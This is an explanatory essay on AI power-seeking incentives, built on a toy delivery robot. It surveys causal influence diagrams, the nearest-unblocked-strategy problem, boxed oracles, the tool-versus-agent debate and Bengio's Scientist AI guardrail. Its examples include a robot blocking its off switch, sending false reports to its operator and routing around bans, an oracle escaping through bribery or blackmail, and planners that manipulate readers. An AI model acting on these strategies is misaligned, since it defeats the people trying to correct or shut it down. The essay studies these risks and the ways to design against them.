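Small models may be less dangerous than large ones even if they are equally disposed to seek power, because a model too weak to gain power or keep itself running can do little harm by trying. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers made this point about the language models available to them, which could not plan independently well enough to meaningfully preserve themselves. The same argument would apply more strongly to a small model.

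The argument holds even if the model has both an incentive and a disposition to seek power, which is useful because the tests of disposition above are hard to interpret. But Chin warns that a model's weakness does not remove the tendency. A more capable successor might be able to act on it, and would need a new argument for its safety.

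## Does taking actions away take the incentive away?

Designers can try to make a capable system safe by taking away the actions it would need to gain power or avoid shutdown. The delivery robot's engineers might disconnect the door closer, which deletes the action from every policy in the class. They might instead block the action's effect by bolting the door open, so that the robot can still press the button but nothing happens. Or they might leave the door working and penalize the robot c points each time it shuts the door.

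Deleting the action and blocking its effect both lower the best possible score from 9 to about 5.3, and the best policy then lets the attendant in. But blocking the effect with a bolt is easier to undo. If a cleaner removes the bolt, a robot that still presses the button can keep people out again, without any change to its software or training.

A penalty changes the robot's objective but leaves it able to shut the door. Shutting the door on every approaching attendant is then worth 9 − c, so the robot does better to let the attendant in only if c is more than about 3.7. If the discount factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9, c would have to be more than about 8.1, because future deliveries would count for more.

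### The causal-path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to look for such incentives before knowing any of these numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, for the relevant facts about the world and for the agent's utility (its score). An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision, so the robot's diagram contains the path

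policy → door → switch → parcels

and another arrow straight from policy to parcels, since the robot also chooses when to deliver.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it matters to the agent's score how its decision affects X. To check this, one keeps the agent's best policy but lets X behave as if the agent had made some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, some such change alters the expected score:

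E[U given X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The robot's best policy scores 9. If the robot still shut the door and lost those deliveries, but the switch behaved as it would under "always deliver", the score would fall to about 4.7. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive over its switch.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. Replacing X's behaviour with its behaviour under another decision then leaves the utility unchanged, so the incentive cannot arise whatever the numbers are. For any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose numbers that produce the incentive, though other numbers may not.

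Disconnecting the door closer removes the arrow from policy to door. That leaves no path from the policy through the switch, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive over the switch. But the switch still affects the parcels. If the robot could set the switch itself, it would never have to stop delivering and would score 10 instead of 5.3. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control. Disconnecting the closer removes the robot's ability to keep itself on, but its objective still favours staying on as much as before.

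Researchers have used the word "incentive" for both. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) counted an incentive for every variable that an agent would benefit from controlling. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstates the incentives that shape a policy, because it includes things the agent cannot bring about. The later definition is better for predicting what this robot will do today, and the earlier one for predicting what would happen if its owner fitted a new arm.

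### A message channel left open

Suppose the robot has no door closer but can send messages to its operator, so that it can report damaged parcels. The diagram now contains a longer path:

policy → message → operator → attendant → switch → parcels

Suppose also that a false report of a wet floor halves the chance that the operator sends the attendant, from 10 to 5 per cent per round. A robot that keeps delivering and sends this report every round scores about 6.9 instead of 5.3. Disconnecting the door closer removed one way for the robot to influence the switch but left this one.

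If the time spent on each message lost the robot more than about 0.24 of a parcel, it would do better to stay silent than to lie. The diagram would look the same either way, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives.

The test also picks out harmless paths. An operator who sees parcels arriving on time may send the attendant less often, so delivering well helps the robot stay on. Few people would want to remove that path, since it gives the robot another reason to do its job.

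A bigger problem is that designers have to get the diagram right. If they leave out the message channel, the test will wrongly show that the robot has no incentive to influence its switch. Everitt and colleagues say that knowing the causal relationships is a challenge for all causal models, but a smaller one here, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. This applies more to a door closer than to an operator's reaction to a message, which the designers don't choose.

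Designers should also be careful which arrows they cut. Everitt and colleagues note that a system may need an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, which requires a path from the button to the decision. The one-bit robot that ignored its stop signal had no such path. A safer design keeps the arrows that carry instructions to the robot and cuts those that let the robot influence whether anyone gives those instructions.

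### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that removing bad actions one at a time will usually fail. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, if designers exclude the option a system rates best, the next best is often a very similar one that the exclusion just misses. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored high on the system's own reward, since the system was attempting it.

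Arbital's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise drugging people by force, including by machine, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Later it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to consider more options.

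The argument needs a substitute action with similar effects. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a case without one. If a program may not play in the centre, one can check the other eight squares and confirm that none has a similar effect. The delivery robot would also lack a substitute if nothing else in the building could hold the door. But if it carries heavy parcels, it can leave one against the door when the attendant comes and collect it afterwards. The robot loses one delivery by blocking the door, and staying on is worth about 4.7 future deliveries, so it gains if the parcel holds the door more than about 21 per cent of the time.

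The system also has to find the substitute action. Suppose that blocking the door takes three moves in the right order, with ten possible moves at each step. A robot that picks moves at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that can predict what heavy objects do to doors might work out the right moves before trying any. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, argues that larger models trained for longer are better at searching for actions that achieve their goals. If he is right, a later model may find a way around a ban that worked on an earlier one.

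When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure in the experiment described earlier, language model agents took the forbidden shortcut more often, but they still left it alone in more than four fifths of the runs, even though it was available and would have helped. In 2026, deployed agents also exceeded limits that people had set for them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

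A system that doesn't choose actions for their consequences has no reason to look for a substitute when one of those actions is taken away. Suppose a robot assigns fixed values to its moves: 3 for shutting the door, 2 for delivering and 1 for waiting. If engineers remove the option to shut the door, the robot delivers. It doesn't start stacking parcels against the door, because it never valued shutting the door as a way to keep people out. Turner and Tadepalli make the related point that a system people can retarget only from one action to another seems less worrying than one they can retarget between final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

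They do not develop the remark, but the robot example shows why both halves are plausible. To get a parcel to a new depot, the robot's owner would have to know which moves lead there and raise the value of each. If the robot chose by outcome instead, the owner could just name the depot and the robot would work out the route. It could work out how to keep the attendant away in the same way.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that he doubted anyone would build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looks doomed. He saw the argument as a reason not to give AI systems explicit goals. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred alternative, agents that choose actions people would approve of, would also end up searching for the best of a very large set of options. They agree that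 lists of bans are a poor foundation, but disagree about whether useful systems can avoid the kind of search that defeats such bans.

### Confinement and fixed lists of answers

Arbital recommends letting a system use only strategies that people have approved, rather than any strategy they have not forbidden. One strict version is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions and, like tool AI, leaves other actions to people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied oracles because controlling a superintelligent AI in general had proved harder than expected. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

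The case for confinement is that the system can affect the world only through its answers, so people have a single channel to watch and can narrow it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) examine the risk that remains if confinement is otherwise perfect. They assume that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or feigned kindness. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises its reward gives such an answer.

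Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a fixed list of answers, and people have removed any that might lead to its release. The oracle would still get more reward by escaping, but no answer on the list lets it escape. As with the disconnected door closer, the restriction removes the ability without changing the objective.

Choosing one of n fixed answers conveys at most log₂ n bits of information. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and a choice among 32 company shares at most five. Five bits are enough to identify the share that will do best next week, which could be very useful. A page of 2,000 characters from a 32-character alphabet can carry 10,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, too many for people to examine one by one as they could with 32 answers.

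The limit is harder to keep when people ask more than one question. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, but that a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. Getting half of the reply from each of two oracles may be unsafe, because the halves can form any of 1,024 messages, and two safe halves can combine into a dangerous one. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, both oracles may gain by contributing to a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding each answer, and shutting down the oracle that gave it, before asking the next question. Each oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, or a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

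Limiting the number of bits in an oracle's answer does not limit the answer's effects. Suppose the delivery robot's operator asks it every morning whether it needs maintenance, and sends the attendant only if it says yes. If the robot always answers no, it can stay on forever without missing a delivery, which is worth 10. This single bit gives it more than the door closer did. A list of answers is safe only if people have also checked what they will do in response to each one.

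### Cutting the path in the objective

The alternative is to leave the system's actions alone and change what counts towards its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which are easy to manipulate harmfully. The method scores an action only by the effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

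To do this, the designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would have developed under it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. The agent can still change the delicate part, but it gains nothing by doing so because the change isn't counted in the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so the short path appears to earn nothing, and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A penalty of 11 points for pushing would also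 have protected the person in this simple case, but the designers would have had to know what to penalise and by how much.

For the delivery robot, the delicate part is the off switch. Suppose the designers score every policy as if the switch worked as it does under "always deliver", and compare this with a penalty of 5 points for using the door closer. If a parcel against the door always holds it, the scores are:

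| Objective | Always deliver | Shut the door on the attendant | Block the door with a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 5.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Parcels, with the penalty | 5.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Parcels, path-specific | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The penalty makes the robot switch from using the door closer to using the parcel, as Yudkowsky would predict. The path-specific objective makes both methods worse than delivering, because each loses the robot a delivery and the time gained by staying on does not count. It would also remove the benefit of a false report to the operator. The designers do not have to think of every method in advance, as long as every method works through the switch. The robot keeps the ability to use these methods but loses the incentive, the reverse of what happens when the engineers disconnect the door closer.

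Removing an incentive to influence something does not prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They treated the users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. The method reduced the drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the system recommended articles at random.

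The method therefore works only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a part like this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. An off switch may not be that stable. A robot with a path-specific objective might stack parcels in the doorway because that shortens its route, accidentally keeping the attendant out, and its objective would give it no reason to move them.

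The designers also need a causal model good enough to estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot supply this estimate, although a simulation can. Someone also has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision. The off switch is an obvious choice for a robot in one corridor. The choice is harder for a system that could gain power through money, computers or people's trust, since its ordinary work may depend on all of them.

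## Is an AI that only gives answers free of the incentive?

A fixed list of approved answers can keep an oracle safe, but nobody could write such a list for a question like how to cure a disease. Defenders of tool AI think a system could answer open questions and still have no incentive to seek power, as long as it only reports what it has worked out. Critics worry that the system will recommend a plan that involves gaining power, and that it will choose its words to get its plan adopted. People in the debate have often confused these two worries.

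### The Google Maps model

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, debated the idea by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss an AI modelled on Google Maps. A driver names a destination, and the program scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then change the settings and ask again, but the program never drives the car. Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code for a general version, which amount to four steps:

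1. Work out from the user's request how desirable each outcome would be.
2. Go through every possible action, predict its outcome from a fixed set of data, and score that outcome.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report this action to the user, with its predicted consequences.

An agent would carry out the action in step 4 instead of reporting it. Karnofsky developed the argument in a 2012 essay criticising the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, and the relevant part appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that in nearly all software, programmers can choose whether the last step reports the action or carries it out. He considered it a category error to say that the reporting version wants anything, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

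He told Tallinn that the program might suggest rewriting its own code or getting more computing hardware, although it could do neither. He agreed that it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and one of them might want to control the world. But he denied that the program itself would try to gain anything.

### One query and two ways to choose the answer

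Suppose the manager of the delivery robot asks a separate planning program how to get the most parcels delivered. The program cannot touch the robot. It recommends a change, and the manager decides whether to make it. If the manager refuses, the robot goes on delivering in every round, which is worth 5.3 parcels. The program could send any of these messages:

| Message | Parcels if the manager agrees | Chance that the manager agrees | Expected parcels |
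|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut the door on the attendant, so that the robot stays on" | 9 | 30% | 6.4 |
| "Ask the attendant to come half as often" | 6.9 | 95% | 6.8 |
| "Shut the door when the attendant comes, to keep out draughts" | 9 | 90% | 8.6 |

A program that follows Karnofsky's four steps scores each plan only by how many parcels it would deliver if the manager agreed. It recommends shutting the door, which keeps people away from the off switch, and gives the real reason. The manager will probably refuse, but that doesn't affect the plan's score. The program needs only an objective over outcomes to reach this plan, and the arithmetic is the same as when the robot chose this policy for itself.

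A different program might choose whichever message is expected to lead to the most parcels. It would send the message about draughts. If that message were unavailable, it would recommend the milder plan, because the manager is much more likely to accept it. This program chooses its output for its effect on the reader, so it has an incentive to mislead.

A comment below *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* draws the distinction in the notation of causal models, where do(X) stands for stepping in to make X happen. If U is the value of the outcome, the program could score an action a in either of these ways:

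E[U | do(people carry out a)]

E[U | do(the program outputs a)]

The upper score assumes people will agree, while the lower one counts everything the message causes, including any persuasion. Karnofsky's argument depends on the upper score, but "predict its outcome" in step 2 could mean either. A programmer who asked only for a prediction of what happens next might get the lower one by accident.

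### Side effects of working out the answer

Tallinn said the prediction step was the part that worried him. Given a very hard question, such as the famous computer science problem of whether P equals NP, a powerful system might take over other machines to work on it. He asked what would guarantee that it didn't. He also suggested that an oracle has an implicit goal, to maximise the probability that its answer is true.

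Karnofsky replied that one can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do all the time. His program would just run a calculation on the data and hardware it already had. This is a good answer if the calculation has a fixed length, because a program that has not found a proof by the end just reports that.

The case that an answer-only AI is free of the incentive is weaker if the program chooses how to continue its own research. Yudkowsky had argued before this exchange that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, for example which information to gather. Such goals can concern only the calculation itself, as when a chess program decides which line to examine next. They become dangerous if the program can also take outside actions, such as renting more computers. Karnofsky proposed that the program display a request for more data and leave the collecting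 to people, at least until they had learned which kinds of collection were safe.

Tallinn put the probability of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. For it to come true, the first general AI would have to be of this type, it would have to produce no side effects or manipulative answers, and nobody could use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky thought this did not quite capture his position. But most of these conditions concern what people would build, so someone could accept Tallinn's estimate and still think the program itself had no incentive to seek power.

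### Too many plans to check

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky pointed out that no program could check every possible action. Twenty steps with 100 options each give 10⁴⁰ possible plans. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to judge which partial plans look promising, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

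A large search affects which plans rank highest, because it can find high-scoring plans that nobody thought to rule out. But it does not by itself give the planner a reason to get its plan adopted, just as it doesn't give a chess program a reason to guard its power cable.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that plans that push the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state are inherently dangerous, whether or not an "agent" produces them. This is plausible for very ambitious requests, since a plan to transform the world would probably need a lot of money, computing power or influence. It is much less plausible for a request like a route across town, where the best plan uses the car the driver already has.

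Karnofsky relied on the user to catch bad plans, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could do this for the plans that matter most. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Karnofsky answered that software developers have often built displays that make a program's conclusions understandable even when its calculations are not. The map in Google Maps is one example, but it works partly because drivers already know what a sensible route looks like.

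Checking can also fail when the program is honest and describes every plan as well as it can. If the manager keeps rejecting plans and asking for the next best, the rejections work like the programmers' penalties in Arbital's example. The manager ends up with the highest-scoring plan whose effect on the attendant is too subtle to notice.

### Is displaying a plan an act?

Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned step 4. Every plan has too many consequences to list, so the program must select which to mention. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful summary would mention the music, but the program would need a model of what people value to pick it out. A program instructed to make the user's beliefs as accurate as possible has to predict how the user will react to different explanations and choose among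 them accordingly.

In an extreme example from the discussion in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die in terrible pain, and that this prediction is almost certainly right. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

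One participant replied that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, and that programmers would have to build in this kind of manipulation deliberately. Another thought the manipulation might arise by default, because a program's output is part of the world and a good general predictor would take it into account. Each is right about a different design, but the disaster can occur only if the program scores its answer by what happens after the patient reads it.

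Yudkowsky did not completely deny in that discussion that tools might be safer. He argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent, even if the word "tool" sounds much safer. The two scores above partly support him, because they are written almost identically but lead to opposite behaviour. But they also show that a safe version exists, at least in theory.

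A system that only makes forecasts can have the same problem. Suppose the manager asks how many parcels the robot will deliver tomorrow, and the program earns a reward for accuracy. If it forecasts none, the manager leaves the robot switched off and the forecast is exactly right, whereas an ordinary forecast might be off by one or two. Everitt and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to analyse this kind of incentive. In this example, the path runs from the forecast to the manager, then to tomorrow's deliveries, and then to the reward.

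*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong. His counterfactual oracle earns the reward it would have received if nobody had read the answer. Forecasting no deliveries then scores badly, because without the forecast the robot would have worked as usual. The reward no longer depends on the actual world, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that world. The method doesn't carry over directly to plans, because a plan that nobody reads has no results to score. For plans, the equivalent is to assume that people follow the advice, as Karnofsky's version does.

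*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that an oracle's answers might also steer users towards easy and useless questions. Rewarding each answer separately, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, would remove the incentive to do this.

### Would the best plan put the AI in charge?

Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even an honest ranking of plans would tend to favour giving the AI control, because the best plan makes the most effective use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, he concluded, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. A plan could do this without saying so openly, either as a side effect or by arranging for people to consult the AI often and always take its advice.

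The argument works in the robot example if we add the option of connecting the planning program to the robot. Suppose the manager can change the robot's instructions only once a day, but the program, once connected, could react in every round and raise the score from 9 to 9.5. A program that follows Karnofsky's four steps would then put "connect me to the robot" at the top of its list. One commenter proposed solving this by instructing the program to suggest a plan and stop, but a reply pointed out that the program could still suggest this plan before stopping.

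For this plan to come first, the program must consider plans that involve itself, it must be able to predict what it would do with more control, and the gain must outweigh anything the user would lose. Google Maps meets none of these conditions, since it compares only routes. A commenter defending Armstrong's argument said that it certainly holds in a toy case, and that the question is how far it generalises.

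The ranking does not fully support the claim in Armstrong's title. If the manager refuses to connect the program, the plan's score stays at 9.5 and the program loses nothing. It would have a reason to bring about the connection only if it chose its messages for their effects. Armstrong partly allows for this when he writes that the AI might be motivated to hide such a plan, depending on how people have programmed its preferences. His argument is therefore good evidence that some power-seeking plans would favour the AI, but it does not show that the AI would try to get them adopted.

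### What remains of Karnofsky's case

By 2016 Karnofsky had largely stopped seeing the difference between tools and agents as a strong reason not to worry about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that in 2012 he had thought this distinction might be why so few experts were concerned. He later decided that most of them had simply not studied the question.

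A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning may make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and that deep learning makes it very hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that the approach would be infeasible.

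These doubts about whether anyone will manage to build the design don't undermine its logic. A program has no incentive to manipulate anyone if it scores plans on the assumption that people carry them out, and describes those plans without regard to whether the reader will agree. Leaving the decision to the reader is also a safeguard against plans whose harm is easy to see.

Karnofsky's assumption that programmers can inspect and set the last step separately has held up less well. In a language model, a single network produces both the plan and the wording, and training shapes the two together. If people rate answers after reading them, training favours wording that leads them to give high ratings. A model trained this way can fall outside Karnofsky's argument even if it only writes text.

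### Evidence from question-answering models

A commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides fairly wrong. The commenter said AI systems had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have expected, but had surprisingly remained extremely non-agentic. The claim about agency is now out of date, since companies also run language models as agents. But Karnofsky's view still gets some support from how much general ability appeared in systems that mostly answered questions.

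Armstrong's argument suggests that such systems might recommend greater use of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a pattern that looks similar. They gave 11 models, which had no search or other tools, 100 requests for advice on investments, studies, careers and new businesses, and asked for five ranked suggestions per request. AI appeared in about 75 per cent of the lists, and usually came first when it appeared. It was in nearly every list about studies and new businesses, but in only 41 per cent of those about investments.

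Those figures cannot establish a bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would mention AI. A second experiment had a better standard of comparison, matched official records of pay. When Trabelsi and colleagues replaced an ordinary job title with a related AI title and changed nothing else, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent. In the records, the AI jobs paid only about 3 per cent more.

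This is good evidence that the models overrate AI as a field, but poor evidence that they seek control. An inflated salary estimate gives the model no additional access, and a model that recommends a degree in machine learning is not asking the user to hand decisions to it. Enthusiasm about AI in the training text would explain both results without any planning by the models. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, which left little room for deliberate strategy.

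The replacement test by Migliarini and colleagues comes closer to Armstrong's prediction, because the model advises on whether a company should keep using it. But the prompt also gives the model a side to argue for, so the test does not show whether models choose their advice for its effect on the company.

A better test would give a model the same planning question several times and change only what the model is told about the reader. In the first version the reader objects to a particular step, in the second the reader has no objection, and in the third a program carries out the plan and no one reads the explanation. If the model just ranks plans and reports the best, its plan and explanation should be much the same in all three. If it words the explanation to get the plan adopted, the step should stay in the plan but be missing from the explanation in the first version.

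## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its predictions cause?

Bengio thinks that both stages of a language model's usual training, imitation of human text and then reinforcement learning, can give it goals that nobody chose. People wrote the text while pursuing their own goals, so a model that imitates it reproduces patterns of goal-seeking. Reinforcement learning can reward flattery and deception, because both can win a rater's approval.

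*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not act on the world or try to please anyone. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it to check actions that AI agents propose.

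*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the predictor at the centre of the design. The predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

Unlike disconnecting the delivery robot's door closer, this design leaves every policy in the class. A predictor is in effect a table that assigns a probability to every question, and the class still contains tables whose errors would lead people into disaster. The argument for the design is that training is very unlikely to select one of them.

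### Separating facts from claims

The first step is to rewrite the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Each item becomes either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement) or a communication act, which records which source said what, and when. A page denying that the Earth is round becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society published this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts.

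For every claim, the design adds an unobserved variable for whether the claim is true, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true to explain why someone made it. Suppose an attendant visits the delivery robot on one day in ten. A porter notes a visit in the logbook on 80 per cent of the days with a visit, and by mistake on 5 per cent of the other days. A system that imitates the logbook learns that such a note appears on 12.5 per cent of days (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). But if there is a note today, the probability that the attendant came is 0.08/0.125, or 64 per cent. When a question is phrased as a factual statement, Scientist AI should give the probability that the statement is true, as in the second calculation.

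It is uncertain how well this would work outside science. Text about politics or business consists almost entirely of claims, so the predictor would see few confirmed facts on these subjects. Bengio and colleagues expect that one underlying fact will usually explain many people's claims more simply than a separate explanation for each, which would favour the factual reading. They present this as an assumption to test. They also specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they rule out starting from an existing language model.

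### A fixed target

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior P₀ on a fixed dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The 64 per cent above is a posterior probability computed with two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are causal models of the whole world, and simpler models get more prior weight. Nobody can compute this posterior, Pₙ, exactly, so a network Q approximates it. Training minimises a loss J(Q) that is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes a set of relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof. Q estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several such sets.

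Because the target is unique, more computing power should bring the network closer to it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with current systems, which they said tend to become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. In this argument, an answer is "honest" if it depends on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what the answer would cause, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

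### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if it never selects a predictor for what its deployed answers cause. This rules out rewarding an answer for its real or predicted effects, and it rules out trying several saved versions on users and keeping the one with the best results. Developers can still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences. The loss then penalizes departures from the posterior, regardless of what people do with the answer. Developers can also add the observed effects of its answers to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

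The forecaster in the earlier example was rewarded for accuracy about tomorrow's deliveries, so there was a causal path from its forecast to its reward. Scientist AI's training has no such path, because the dataset is complete before the predictor answers anything. Extra computers or a more predictable world would not lower its loss on that dataset. This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it answers the worry that a system trained for accuracy would seek power to become more accurate.

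A company could restore the path without changing the algorithm. If it drops the versions that customers dislike and develops the others further, it is selecting predictors by the consequences of their predictions. The requirement forbids this too, so it limits how a company can respond to its market.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, using relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior unchanged. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a number line in each round, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the point to +5 by forecasting a 75 per cent chance of a step right whenever the point is below +5, and of a step left whenever it is above. The prior is symmetric between left and right, so an invariant predictor must give mirrored forecasts at mirrored positions. If it favours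 right at −3, it must favour left at +3. The predictor that steers to +5 favours right at both positions, so it is not invariant.

A predictor that steers to 0 favours right at −3 and left at +3, so it passes the test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. An outcome like "people can no longer switch the system off" has no obvious mirror image that is equally probable, so the formal definition may give the least protection in the cases that matter most. The informal rule against rewarding consequences doesn't have this gap. How the rule and the formal definition are related is largely an open question.

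### A guardrail that withholds answers

A guardrail of ordinary code around the predictor releases or withholds each answer. People describe a harmful event H in plain language, for example that the system has reduced their ability to shut it down. The code uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by α or more. Going from a 1 per cent chance of harm to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so with α = 0.5 the code would withhold the answer.

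A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would all pass the guardrail, but if their effects add, the chance of harm rises from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that, when the guardrail uses the exact posterior, all the released answers together raise the log-odds of H by no more than a second limit, A_safe. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false in an emergency.

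The guardrail does choose outputs for their consequences. The design confines such choices to code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. The main theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

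R_shell and C_bad both depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when the networks have random starting weights, before any training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step.

The proof starts from the dangerous fraction of each band, which is at most R_shell before training. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Every trained network falls into some band, so the overall probability of a dangerous one is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

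Suppose R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. In practice, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for thinking they are small.

R_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the probability of this would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

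However, a single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. A network that gives the same probability of harm whether or not a reply goes out would detect no increase in any of them. If one random network in a million had this flaw, the relevant fraction would be around 10⁻⁶. Training has to include questions about harm, so a flaw this broad would probably raise the loss, and training would tend to remove it. But R_shell is the worst fraction in any band, including bands that training soon leaves.

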